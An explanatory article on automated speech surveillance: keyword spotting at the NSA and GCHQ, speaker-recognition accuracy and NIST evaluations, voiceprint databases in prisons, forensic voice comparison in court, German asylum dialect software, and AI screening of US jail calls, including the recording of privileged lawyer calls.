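Campbell (1999), a report to the European Parliament on communications surveillance, found no evidence that any intelligence agency was using a system to pick out telephone calls by the words people said. It also found no evidence that the technology was accurate enough to be worth using. Many press reports in the 1990s had suggested that agencies could select calls this way.

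Campbell cited a test on American telephone conversations in which a system found between 45% and 68% of the occurrences of 22 keywords, with 10 false alarms an hour for each keyword. The system would have scored about −2 on the measure that NIST introduced later. Canada's signals intelligence agency had been paying a Montreal research institute since 1990 to build a word spotter for noisy calls. After three years, the institute concluded that the best approach was probably to build a recogniser with a large vocabulary first, as BBN later did.

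In 2001, a European Parliament inquiry into the Echelon interception network also concluded that machines could not yet recognise words accurately enough regardless of who was speaking. At the time, the German foreign intelligence service was searching faxes and telexes for its search terms, but not speech.

The leaked documents partly support these doubts. The NSA was already running BBN's recogniser at its headquarters by about 1999, so the technology was further along than outsiders could tell. GCHQ licensed the software in 2002 and began using it in operations around 2004, but five years later the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group reported that the software's unaided transcripts had not been accurate enough to have any value.

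GCHQ got results by adjusting the recogniser's language model, the part that estimates how likely each word is, to favour particular words or strings. Its staff first used this to find telephone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug runners. The system was highly reliable at detecting the numbers, although the recogniser's overall error rate was above 100%. In a later case, it recognised the digits accurately enough for GCHQ to give analysts the number itself. This was easier than finding a single word, probably because a telephone number contains many digits and digits come from a very small vocabulary.

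Accuracy on individual words also varied greatly. In recordings of mostly Northern Irish speakers, BBN's recogniser got 42% of all words right, but it recognised 94% of the 17 occurrences of "craic", an Irish word for fun or news.

The NSA's programme was broader. In 2004 the agency introduced analysts to a prototype of RHINEHART, which later found the Iranian call about the new government in Iraq. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!*, the NSA newsletter article that described that search, reports that staff were using RHINEHART across many missions and languages by August 2006. It also reports that more than 200 analysts had access to some of the agency's tools for searching audio, images and text. The first version of the speech search, an idea staff called "Google for Voice", relied on commercial software from a start-up called Nexidia.

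VoiceRT, which the NSA was about to install in Baghdad, searched for keywords and identified the language, dialect and speaker. It was part of a programme to cut by 90% the time between intercepting a communication and producing usable intelligence. *RHINEHART, VoiceRT, how NSA converted spoken words into text* (Paganini, 2015) describes a later system, SPIRITFIRE, as VoiceRT's replacement.

Another memo, the NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011), says the agency planned to make SPIRITFIRE available throughout the organisation in 2012. Spanish was its most mature language and had the most accurate keyword search. One new user in Texas found an unreported call from a drug trafficking target the morning after his training. Pashto and Farsi were harder because the agency had few transcribed recordings, and noisy radio intercepts made the results much worse.

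The memos show that these tools existed and that analysts found valuable calls with them. They do not report how many calls the NSA searched, how often a match was wrong or how many relevant calls the tools missed. VoiceRT's capacity of a million recordings a day was a design target, and SPIRITFIRE, planned for 2012, may not have arrived on time. In every example of use that The Intercept found in the leaked documents, the agency appeared to have intercepted the calls abroad. When The Intercept asked about conversations that include Americans, Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the US intelligence director, would neither confirm nor deny that the NSA had any particular capability.

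GCHQ's experience suggests that an agency's ability to search calls for keywords is a poor guide to how much it does so. After about five years of operational work, GCHQ had deployed several detectors for numbers but only one for other keywords. One obstacle was that analysts were reluctant to suggest words to search for. The working group expected keyword search to remain less useful in the short term than identifying speakers, or even just their sex.

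### What a word list cannot tell

A system gets a perfect term-weighted value if it finds every occurrence of the chosen words and reports nothing else. Those words may still not lead to relevant calls. Keyword search has the same weakness in text, where there are no speech recognition errors.

Campbell illustrates this with a search for documents about subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus. Searching for "Airbus" and related words may return a report about subsidies for exports shipped on an Airbus. It may also miss a financial analysis of a company in the Airbus consortium that never mentions Airbus by name. Adding more search words reduces such misses but brings in more irrelevant material. Requiring two words to occur together reduces irrelevant material but increases misses. If a system finds each word 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it will find both in only 49% of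 the calls that contain them.

In 2006, the NSA suggested keywords for finding calls about explosives, including "operation", "detonator", "hydrogen peroxide", "Baghdad" and the name of Pervez Musharraf, then president of Pakistan. Depending on the context, most of these words could also come up in calls that had nothing to do with explosives. People also use "operation" when they talk about surgery, and hydrogen peroxide is a common disinfectant and hair bleach. In Baghdad, where the NSA was about to install VoiceRT, the city's name must have come up in many ordinary calls. Anyone discussing the news from Pakistan might mention Musharraf.

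News can also change what a keyword match means. The day after a bombing, thousands of people may use the same words as the bombers, including relatives checking that everyone is safe. A word list cannot distinguish a threat from a joke or from a victim's account of someone else's threat. A person who listens after the machine has flagged the call can often tell the difference by the tone of voice or the rest of the conversation.

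People who expect surveillance can avoid suspicious words. If two smugglers agree to call a delivery "the wedding", a search for drug terms will miss their calls, however accurate the recogniser is. If investigators later learn the code, they can search older recordings for it, which is one reason the NSA valued the ability to go back through months of traffic. But that search will also return the calls of people planning real weddings. IARPA's next programme, MATERIAL, launched in 2017, added subject areas to its searches, so a system had to identify what a recording was about as well as which words it contained.

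## Identifying speakers by voice

Smugglers can evade a word list by calling a delivery "the wedding", and a search by number by using a new telephone. Speaker identification, or voice matching, can still find them because their voices stay the same. Its accuracy depends heavily on how similar the recordings are and how many stored voices the machine compares with each call.

### From a recording to a likelihood ratio

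A modern system converts a recording of any length into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Sigona and Grimaldi, 2024) tested a typical system. As in speech recognition, software first measures the energy in different frequency bands. A neural network with more than 20 million adjustable parameters then combines these measurements, giving some moments more weight than others, and produces 192 numbers. Its developers trained it on recordings of thousands of people so that two recordings of the same person should give similar vectors even if the words differ.

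A stored vector of this kind is called a voiceprint. James Wayman, an expert on voice recognition standards, told The Intercept (2018) that the term can mislead because it implies a physical trait, when the software captures behaviour.

The simplest way to compare two vectors, a and b, is to calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

score(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is what we get when we multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add up the results. The bottom is the vectors' lengths multiplied together. For vectors with only two numbers each, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96. The highest possible score is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction.

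A score of 0.6 means little on its own, because noise or a bad line can lower the scores of true matches. Researchers therefore score many pairs of recordings whose speakers they know, and work out how common each score is when the speakers are the same and when they are different. This step, called calibration, turns a score into a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(score | same speaker) / P(score | different speakers)

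If the likelihood ratio is 50, the score is 50 times as common among pairs of recordings from the same speaker as among pairs from different speakers. The odds that the suspect is speaking also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 50 to 1. If the caller could equally well be the suspect or any of 1,000 other people, the odds before the comparison are 1 to 1,000. The voice evidence raises them to 50 to 1,000, a probability of just under 5%.

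### Equal error rate and detection cost

Researchers often summarise a system's accuracy by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally frequent. This makes systems easy to compare, but few agencies would want to use that threshold. At that setting, a system with an equal error rate of 4% would produce about 40 false matches if it compared a call with the voices of 1,000 people other than the speaker.

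NIST, which also tests keyword search, uses a measure that penalises false matches more heavily. NIST (2024) defines it as a detection cost:

cost = P_miss + β × P_FA, where β = (1 − P_target) / P_target

P_miss is the share of true matches that the system misses, and P_FA is the share of different-speaker comparisons that it wrongly accepts. P_target is the assumed probability that the person is speaking in the recording. NIST calculates the cost at P_target values of 1% and 0.5%, which make β equal to 99 and 199, and averages the two results. A perfect system scores 0, and one that never reports a match scores 1. For example, at a P_target of 1%, a system that misses 20% of true matches and has a false-match rate of 0.1% has a cost of 0.2 + 99 × 0.001, or about 0.30.

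The system must report a match whenever its likelihood ratio exceeds β. At a target probability of 1%, the odds before the comparison are 1 to 99, so a likelihood ratio of 99 makes them even. This threshold works only if the ratios are accurate, so the cost function also penalises poor calibration, which the equal error rate does not measure.

### Checking one identity and searching a list

A bank that asks whether a caller is a particular customer makes one comparison. An agency that looks for anyone on a watch list compares each caller with every voice on the list, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false-match rate is 0.1% per comparison, the list has 1,000 voices and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a caller who is not on the list is:

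1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

The chance of a false match would be about 10% with 100 voices on the list, rising to near certainty with 10,000. To cut the chance to 1% for a list of 1,000, the agency would need a false-match rate of about one in 100,000 per comparison. That would require a higher threshold, which would cause more misses.

Comparisons are correlated, because a noisy recording or an ordinary-sounding speaker may resemble many stored voices at once. False matches therefore cluster in fewer calls, and the chance that a given call produces at least one is lower than the 63% expected if comparisons were independent. The average is still one false match per call, so 10,000 such calls in a day would produce about 10,000 false matches. An agency can reduce that number by comparing each caller only with people of the same sex who speak the same language. It can also have the machine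 return a few candidates for an analyst to hear, though all of them will be wrong if the speaker is not in the database. INTERPOL's voice database, launched in 2018, returns a list of likely candidates in this way, according to Filter's *Correctional Phone Service Collects Biometric Data of People Who Talk With Prisoners*.

NIST's evaluation does not measure this problem directly, because its rules require a system to judge each pair of voices without using information about any other person in the test. A buyer who sees a low error rate from such a test still has to work out what error rate to expect when the system compares a voice against a list.

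### The 2024 NIST evaluation

NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, when ten systems made 4,000 comparisons (Greenberg, 2024, *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*). The NSA has funded this work from the start. In January 2026, the speaker recognition conference Odyssey 2026 (2026) invited papers about the 2024 evaluation, which was still the latest.

The recordings came from people outside North America who spoke Tunisian Arabic, French and English. They telephoned friends and relatives and filmed themselves talking. For each known person, a system received one or three samples, each containing about 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech. The recordings to be checked contained between 5 and 60 seconds of speech. NIST excluded comparisons between men and women, which would have been easier.

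In *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues report an equal error rate of 5.96% with only the training recordings NIST specified, and 3.60% with other material added. The additions included telephone calls by about 400 Tunisian Arabic speakers and a network already trained on speech in 128 languages. The better system's detection cost was 0.366, so at NIST's strict thresholds it may have missed up to 37% of true matches on average, about ten times its equal error rate.

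The researchers recalibrated their systems after the evaluation and then separated the results by condition:

| Recordings compared | Equal error rate, specified training data | Equal error rate, added training data | Detection cost, added training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.85% | 3.37% | 0.331 |
| Same type of recording | 4.68% | 2.98% | 0.269 |
| Telephone call and video sound | 6.51% | 3.77% | 0.393 |
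| Same language | 5.37% | 3.16% | 0.311 |
| Different languages | 5.83% | 3.59% | 0.350 |

With the added training data, comparing a telephone call with sound from a video raised the detection cost by 46%, while a change of language raised it by only 13%. This matters to an agency that compares telephone intercepts with a sample of the target's voice from a speech posted online.

The small effect of language may not hold elsewhere. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, say that accuracy falls significantly when the language changes, and blame the field's reliance on English recordings. In the TidyVoice *Challenge Description*, the organisers also criticise NIST for using few languages and data that outsiders cannot freely obtain. Both accounts could be right, because Villalba and colleagues had adapted their system to Arabic and French.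 An agency could not adapt its system this way without recordings in a target's second language.

Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that some systems did better with three ten-second samples of the known person than with three 60-second samples, and that the differences were smaller than they had expected. Very short intercepted calls are a separate problem, because the agency cannot ask the target to say more. Villalba and colleagues treated recordings with less than 15 seconds of speech as a separate condition and adapted part of their system to it. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the official analysis to the amount of speech, the number of samples and recordings with several speakers.

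Adaptation to the recordings seems to matter as much as the choice of network. In *Xi+* (2025), single networks that compared vectors by cosine had equal error rates of 11.7% to 18.4% on the same evaluation. The training data also differed, so adaptation can't explain the whole gap between these results and the 3.60%.

Calibration was even more fragile. Villalba and colleagues calibrated one of their networks on scores from 20 speakers whose recordings they had already used to adapt the system. Its detection cost, a measure of its errors, was 1.04 in the evaluation, slightly worse than never reporting a match. When they calibrated the same network on scores from speakers left out of the adaptation, the detection cost fell to 0.395. An agency that calibrates its system on familiar voices could make a similar mistake and not notice until it tested the system on new ones.

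### Disguised and synthetic voices

Unlike NIST's speakers, some of the NSA's targets had reason to hide who they were. In 2007, analysts noticed that the voices of two suspected al-Qaeda associates had frequencies outside the normal human range. In later recordings from Yemen, Afghanistan and Iraq, other targets sounded like cartoon chipmunks. The Intercept reported from leaked newsletters that by 2010 the agency had software to find such altered voices, and that it detected at least 80 examples in Yemen after scanning more than a million pieces of audio. The count does not include altered voices that the software missed.

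Speech generators are a harder problem because they can imitate a particular person and sound natural. A criminal who uses one can avoid a match with his own voice or cause a false match with someone else's. ASVspoof, a series of public competitions for detectors of artificial speech, began in 2015. Detectors in these competitions have generally been much better at recognising speech from generators represented in their training data than from unfamiliar ones. Telephone compression can also remove some of the traces that detectors rely on. A low error rate in such a competition is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on phone calls made with newer generators.

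### Voice matching at the NSA and GCHQ

The NSA has used automatic speaker recognition since at least 2003. According to leaked documents from 2004 to 2012, analysts used it to confirm that recordings of Saddam Hussein were genuine and to identify Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a leader of al-Qaeda, in audio posted online. For targets like these, the agency had plenty of recordings of the target's voice and was checking for only one person.

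When Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, visited the United Nations in New York in 2007, the NSA obtained legal authorisation and targeted the telephones of as many of the 143 Iranian delegates as it could. Software removed silence, searched for keywords and known voices, and found calls by the Iranian foreign minister. The other people on these lines were mostly members of one delegation, so there were far fewer voices to confuse with the target's than on an international cable.

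By 2010, the NSA's VoiceRT system could process more than 25 foreign languages. GCHQ used its own system on political leaders in the Middle East and elsewhere. In 2009, GCHQ was reporting on one of Iraq's vice presidents faster than the NSA, which gave up its own effort against him. According to a 2010 newsletter, voice identification helped with triage by letting analysts confirm that a speaker was a Chinese leader and "not a guy from the doughnut shop".

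The man from the doughnut shop also benefits, because nobody has to listen to his call. Timothy Edgar, a former White House adviser on intelligence, made this point to The Intercept. But the machine still has to analyse the man's voice to rule him out, and an agency that wants to find a target on any telephone has a reason to collect more calls.

The newsletters describe early versions as slow and prone to crashes. As with keyword search, The Intercept's account gives no rate of false matches or misses for any of its examples. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the account. It is unclear from the documents whether the agency has made voiceprints from the calls of ordinary Americans.

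### Voiceprints of prisoners and the people they call

American prisons have built voice databases whose size is much less secret. The Intercept (2019), working with The Appeal, found that these databases held the voiceprints of more than 200,000 prisoners. New York had enrolled about 92% of its nearly 50,000 prisoners. The main product was Investigator Pro, from the telephone company Securus. The US Defense Department had put $50 million into the product's underlying technology.

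Prisoners had little choice about enrolling. In Texas they had to enrol to make calls. In Pinal County, Arizona, those who refused could phone only their lawyers, and a contract in Alachua County, Florida, provided for "a covert voice print enrollment process". The Appeal reported that jails could also keep the voiceprints of people held awaiting trial, even after they were acquitted or their charges were dropped.

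Jails use the software partly to check whether a prisoner is calling with someone else's personal identification number. Because the number shows who the caller claims to be, the software has to compare the voice with only one voiceprint. If the two seem to differ, it can flag the call as suspicious. Unusually, a miss (failing to recognise the right prisoner) puts an honest caller under suspicion, while a false match allows a prisoner to use someone else's number undetected.

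The system can also search for the voices of people outside prison. New York's officials confirmed that investigators could search for other calls containing the voice of someone who had received a call. They said these people's voiceprints would not include names. The aim is to find outsiders who talk to several prisoners, but lawyers, relatives of two prisoners and campaigners for prisoners' rights may do so for ordinary reasons.

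Such a search involves a huge number of comparisons. The Intercept estimated from contract documents that New York's database could hold over 20 million calls. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a search for one outsider's voice would return about 20,000 calls by other people. Even a rate of one in a million would return 20, perhaps enough to make someone who calls only a son or a brother appear to have a network of contacts.

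*Listening Beyond The Bars* (2020) quotes a claim by Securus that its software has "near perfect fidelity", a phrase that includes neither a miss rate nor a false-match rate. The Associated Press (2019) examined the system in Florida's jails and found unanswered questions, including what would happen if the software mistook one person's voice for another's. The EFF, a digital rights group, examined Securus's patents and reported that the company later considered further uses for voice databases. Securus's parent company told the EFF that it would review its open patents, but Prison Legal News reported that Securus was still marketing voice recognition to prison officials.

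### Voice comparison in court

A wrong match matters most if it is used as evidence. Forensic experts compare an unknown voice, often from a wiretap, with a suspect's. Some listen, some measure features such as vowel frequencies, some inspect plots of the sound and some use automatic systems. Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, describe these methods and the ways experts express their conclusions, from a likelihood ratio to a plain identification.

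Scientific American's *Voice Analysis Should Be Used with Caution in Court* (2017) reported a collection of two dozen disputed cases from around the world and cited INTERPOL figures indicating that half of forensic experts were still using discredited audio techniques.

Reformers want laboratories to test their methods under the conditions of the case. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, trace such demands to the 1960s. A laboratory would test its method on recordings of known speakers from the relevant population, with the same kind of speech, noise, telephone line and length as the recordings in the case. It would then count the errors or measure how misleading the likelihood ratios were. A good result on clean studio recordings would not be enough, because recordings in real cases are commonly poor and differ in speaking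 style and conditions (Enzinger, 2016).

Sigona and Grimaldi tested their system on simulated police interviews and calls to a call centre, with added echo, office noise and telephone compression. The test included 111 same-speaker comparisons and 9,720 different-speaker comparisons. The system did better than earlier ones under these conditions, but the recordings came from only 61 speakers. A laboratory analysing a shouted call in another language would need a new test.

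The practical objection is also that suitable recordings may not exist, and collecting them for every combination of language, telephone and speaking style is expensive. Journalismfund.eu, summarising an investigation of court cases, reported that experts still made limited use of voice databases and consistent statistics, and that linguists and engineers disagreed about methods. British practitioners who agreed on a common position in 2007 accepted the reasoning behind likelihood ratios, but argued that too little was known about how voices vary in the population to calculate the ratios. American guidance from OSAC, a forensic standards body, still lists the British position among several ways of reporting a conclusion.

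Practitioners also defend a role for human judgement alongside software, and Sigona and Grimaldi partly agree. They think an expert may need to select the usable parts of a recording and should justify the selection. A lack of suitable data is a good reason not to invent a precise number, but it is a poor reason to trust an expert's verbal opinion instead, because nobody has measured that opinion's error rate under the same conditions either.

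Criminal Legal News reported on one experiment, based on the recordings in a real case, in which an automatic system outperformed every human listener. The listeners were not trained in voice comparison, so the result supports using a tested system rather than asking judges or jurors to compare voices by ear, but it does not show how trained experts would have performed.

Courts do not always get to examine the method. In 2015, prosecutors in New York asked a federal judge to admit a software comparison of a terrorism defendant's voice with that of a masked man in a propaganda video. Identity Week reported that the prosecutors knew of no federal court that had ruled on the technique. In another case, a computer scientist used algorithms to link four false distress calls to Nate Libby. Libby accepted a plea deal, according to Criminal Legal News, so no jury decided whether the match was reliable.

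### The trial of Medhanie Berhe

In June 2016, Sudan handed Italy a man whom Italian and British authorities believed to be Medhanie Yehdego Mered, an Eritrean people smuggler known as "the General". The prisoner said he was Medhanie Tesfamariam Berhe, a refugee. Italian police had recorded Mered's phone calls in 2014, so experts could compare his voice with the prisoner's.

The New Arab's *Mistaken identity* reports that the prosecution's test used software for Egyptian Arabic because the program did not cover Tigrinya, the language in the case. Speaker recognition must be calibrated with suitable recordings, even though it doesn't depend on recognising words. Scores from pairs of Egyptian speakers may not show how similar two different Tigrinya speakers usually sound. The result could therefore be misleading whichever side it favoured.

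The defence commissioned another test in 2017, with software that included Tigrinya. This was probably a more suitable comparison. The expert was a professor at the University of Salento, apparently the same Grimaldi who later helped to test the forensic system described above. He told the court that there was "99 percent certainty" that the smuggler's voice was not the prisoner's. That figure is hard to interpret because the probability that the men were different people also depends on how likely that was before anyone compared the voices. A likelihood ratio would have measured only how strongly the recordings supported the defence.

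There was much other evidence. A DNA test showed that the prisoner was the son of an Eritrean woman who had identified him as Berhe. The prosecutors maintained that Berhe was only an alias (Bagnoli 2018, *Mered's trial*). A second DNA test in 2018 ruled out the prisoner as the father of Mered's wife's child. One of the smuggler's victims recognised Mered in a photograph and testified that he had never met the prisoner.

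In July 2019, the judges accepted that the authorities had the wrong man and ordered Berhe's release, the German broadcaster DW reported. They still convicted him of abetting traffickers and sentenced him to the time he had already served and a fine of more than $100,000, according to VOA. In *The Paradox of Humanitarian Recognition*, Berhane mentions both a genetic test and voice recognition software when describing Berhe's release. The voice comparison supported the DNA tests and the witnesses, but Berhe stayed in custody for about 20 months after the defence's result.

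### Inferring origin from dialect

Germany's asylum office, the BAMF, uses software to estimate which language or dialect an applicant speaks, as a clue to where the person comes from. The software compares a recording of the applicant with patterns from groups of speakers, not with an earlier recording of the same person, so the error rates of speaker identification do not apply.

The office introduced the system in 2017, after a German soldier had obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research describes this scandal and the large number of asylum seekers in 2015 and 2016 as the background. By October 2017 the office had produced 1,200 usable analyses, according to a question from members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and it planned to use the software nationwide by April 2018.

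A correctly identified dialect can still be misleading about a speaker's nationality. Dialects cross borders, and someone may have learned to speak from parents from another country or changed dialect after years in exile. An evaluation that counts only misidentified dialects leaves out these errors about nationality.

Officials have said that the software is only an aid, and one describes it in DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* as an additional source of information for uncovering inconsistencies. But AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* reports that it has strongly influenced some people's cases. It also quotes a computational linguist from the centre that sells the office its training data, who called the approach "pretty much hopeless". At an assumed error rate of 15%, the software would misidentify the dialect of 150 of every 1,000 truthful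 applicants, whom officials might then question more suspiciously.

In a freedom of information request titled *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification*, Ozkul (2022) asked BAMF for its evaluation results and current error rate, and whether applicants could dispute a result and have a linguist analyse their speech. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, concluded that BAMF's digital tools were expensive, prone to error and rarely helpful. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that information about such systems has become harder to obtain, which makes it difficult for applicants to challenge their use.

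## Screening prison and jail calls

American prisons and jails screen phone calls for what people say and who is speaking. This is the best-documented police use of automatic transcript screening, because reporters have obtained contracts and emails through records requests and lawyers have sued over the recordings. Two companies, Securus and Global Tel Link (GTL), run most of the phone systems.

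### From recording to referral

In New York City's jails, a message at the start of each call warns both parties that they are being recorded, and signs in English and Spanish tell detainees that using the phone counts as consent, according to the city Department of Investigation's *DOI Issues Review of an Investigation by City Department of Correction* (2023). Software used to screen recorded calls transcribes them and looks for listed words or, in newer products, for certain kinds of conversation. Employees of the jail or the software company review what the software flags and refer anything they consider important to investigators.

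The product with the fullest public record is Verus, from LEO Technologies, a company founded by former law enforcement officers. It works with a jail's existing phone system and uses Amazon's speech recognition to transcribe calls in near real time. Investigators can set alerts for keywords or search older transcripts. Verus also translates between Spanish and English, which can add errors. By late 2021, dozens of jails and prisons in seven states had used it, according to BusinessLIVE's *AI is just a phone call away in US prisons* (2021), which draws on emails and contracts from eight states.

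Jails originally bought Verus as an extra. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that many of the big prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service. Smaller firms sell it too. In August 2026, the sheriff of Orleans Parish, which covers New Orleans, signed a contract with Bancroft Global for AI to monitor prisoners' calls. She hopes to learn about criminal networks and find deputies who smuggle contraband into the jail, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

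Whoever chooses the keywords for Verus can single out a group, although LEO Technologies calls the system unbiased because it works only from the transcribed words and investigators cannot search by race, religion or other protected characteristics. Staff in Suffolk County, New York, sometimes searched for "mara", a Spanish word that can mean a gang or a group of friends. Elsewhere, Verus scanned calls for the Spanish word for lawyer. The transcripts are not neutral either, because speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents and dialects than with others.

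In July 2026, LEO added a product that identifies callers by voice. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, reports that the company promised qualified staff would review every finding before anyone acts on it. This review may add little for voice matches unless the staff have special training, because untrained listeners can do worse than software.

### What Suffolk County's figures measure

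The sheriff of Suffolk County asked the US government for $700,000 to pay for Verus, which his office called a key tool against gangs and violent crime. The county used it to monitor more than 2.5 million calls between April 2019 and May 2020. According to county documents cited by BusinessLIVE, this led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls.

This ratio does not measure the software's precision, because the published figures omit the number of calls that Verus flagged. Assuming each report came from a different call, about one flag in ten was useful if Verus flagged 1,000 calls, and fewer than one in a thousand if it flagged 100,000. The ratio does not measure recall either, because it would be the same whether only 96 calls were relevant and Verus found them all, or it found 96 and missed thousands.

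The two numbers are also hard to interpret. The county scanned up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month, or at most 8.4 million minutes over 14 months. That averages less than three and a half minutes a call, so the 2.5 million calls probably include many very short ones and perhaps some that nobody answered. One report may draw on several calls, and the county itself labelled the reports "actionable". Staff circulated a regular brief on prisoners whom Verus had flagged for illegally collecting unemployment benefits. Another official report was about a prisoner who told his father that the jail was covering up a Covid-19 outbreak and talked about contacting the media. It is unclear whether the 96 include reports like these.

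Undersheriff Kevin Catalina, who helped run the programme, said that Verus made staff more efficient because they could concentrate on keywords instead of listening to hours of calls. Any filter would have this advantage, since nobody could have listened to 2.5 million calls. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, questioned whether 96 reports justified searching so many conversations. To answer her, the county would have to publish what each report led to.

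### Securus's model for "contemplated" crimes

Securus began building its own AI tools in 2023 from its archive of recorded calls, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The company trained one model on seven years of calls in Texas prisons. By late 2025, it had been testing a broader model for about a year, at locations it would not name. The model can also analyse video calls, text messages and emails, and human agents decide whether to act on what it flags. Securus president Kevin Elder told MIT Technology Review that a large language model could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

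Such a model could in principle detect a smuggling plan that contains none of the words on an agency's list, but its mistakes would be much harder to identify. When Verus flags the word "detonator", a listener can play the recording and check that someone said it. If a model flags two people as contemplating a robbery and no robbery follows, they may have been joking or changed their minds, or the jail may have stopped them. An evaluator therefore could not count errors from later crimes alone. People would have to judge a large sample of conversations without seeing the model's output, and they would often disagree.

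The company says it could build models for particular states or counties, according to Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*. This is sensible, since speech recognisers have done much better after training on the kind of speech they will process. For the same reason, a good result in Texas would be weak evidence of how well the screening would work in a New York jail.

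Prisoners know that the phone company records their calls, but they probably don't know that it may train a model on the recordings. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, objected that Securus was "actually charging them while collecting their data". Many prisoners who refused to be recorded would lose their only practical way to stay in touch with their families.

### Claims of prevented violence and trafficking

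Catalina said that Verus had prevented suicides, uncovered human trafficking, and prevented and solved violent crimes. Securus says its monitoring has helped stop trafficking, smuggling and gang activity. Scripps News notes that the company gave no specific examples of how AI had contributed.

The few detailed cases come from the companies or their customers. Good Morning America described an alleged plot to smuggle drugs into a jail in the soles of orthopaedic shoes, but its source was LEO Technologies' internal reports. LEO's *Verus Featured in Sheriff & Deputy Magazine* quotes Suffolk County's sheriff, Errol Toulon Jr., on a case involving the gang MS-13. Toulon said that monitoring a woman's calls with her jailed boyfriend was one of the ways investigators broke the case. This is better evidence because he identified the calls that mattered, but he credited monitoring in general, and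 investigators who already suspected her could have listened to those calls without software to flag them.

Some prisoners probably do arrange crimes by phone. The New York City Department of Investigation, which monitors jail calls itself and has no software to sell, says detainees have used the phones to commit crimes with accomplices inside and outside jail. This supports monitoring calls, but it doesn't show that the software finds crimes staff would otherwise have missed, as the companies claim. To test that claim, a jail could record when the machine flagged each call, what staff already knew and what happened next. It could also compare the results with those from spending the same number of hours on calls that experienced staff chose.

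BusinessLIVE reports no error rate for Verus, and Prison Phone Justice and Scripps News report none for the Securus model. Unlike the BND, jails keep their recordings, so they could estimate misses by checking a random sample of unflagged calls. If one unflagged call in 1,000 were relevant, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. At three and a half minutes a call, listening to the sample would take roughly 580 hours, which is a lot of work for a small jail but not for a national phone company.

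### Recorded calls with lawyers

Conversations between prisoners and their lawyers are confidential by law, and jails are not supposed to record them. The usual safeguard is a do-not-record list of lawyers' phone numbers, which the system uses to leave the recorder off when a prisoner dials one of them. Because the system relies on the number, the safeguard fails if a lawyer uses a new phone with an unlisted number or someone enters the number incorrectly.

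Failures to keep privileged calls private have been common. The Intercept's *Securus Settles Lawsuit Alleging Improper Recording of Privileged Inmate Calls* (2016) reports that leaked Securus data included at least 57,000 calls to lawyers. Some of the lawyers confirmed they had arranged for their calls to be private. The settlement of an unrelated lawsuit in Austin, Texas, required the sheriff's office to set up an online do-not-record list and a log showing when law enforcement had listened to a privileged call.

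Settlements elsewhere varied greatly in what they gave the people Securus had recorded. In California, a judge ruled that the plaintiffs would have to prove that Securus had intended to record privileged calls, and an appeals court declined to review the decision. The Register (2020) reported that Securus then agreed to pay $840,000 in legal costs and up to $20,000 to each of three named plaintiffs, and to create a "private call" option. The company denied wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Inmates, Attorneys Settle California Prison Call Recording Suit* (2020) reported that other members of the class received no money.

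A case over recorded attorney-client conversations at the Leavenworth Detention Center in Kansas produced a $3.7 million fund for about 750 people, of which nearly $1.3 million was for legal fees and costs. CoreCivic ran the prison and Securus made the recordings, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Private Prison Must Pay $3.7 Million After Recording Attorney-Client Conversations*. In Maine, three lawyers alleged in 2020 that Securus had recorded their calls and shared some with law enforcement (Shaak, *Class Action Claims Securus Technologies Records, Shares Attorney-Client-Privileged Calls*). Securus was still contesting similar claims there in November 2021, as Reutter reported in *$900,000 Settlement in Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Securus Recorded California Prisoner-Attorney Calls*.

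The best account of how a list fails comes from New York City. In December 2020, the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office, found recordings of its own lawyers' calls among the evidence that prosecutors had handed over. Securus then audited calls from March 2020 to February 2021:

| Defender organisation | Phone numbers affected | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bronx Defenders | 12 | 102 |
| Brooklyn Defender Services | 105 | 1,547 |
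| Legal Aid Society | 158 | 1,302 |
| Neighborhood Defender Service of Harlem | 20 | 630 |
| New York County Defender Services | 27 | 347 |
| Total | 322 | 3,928 |

Most of the causes were mundane. Many lawyers had begun working from home during the pandemic and sent in their personal numbers. A Securus Technologies employee marked some numbers as private only for calls from one site, so the system recorded calls to them from every other jail. The jail authority mistook one list from the Legal Aid Society for a duplicate and never sent it to Securus. Securus said that only about half of the calls were to lawyers' numbers and the rest were to others, such as social workers. But social workers may belong to a client's legal team, so recording the other half was not necessarily harmless.

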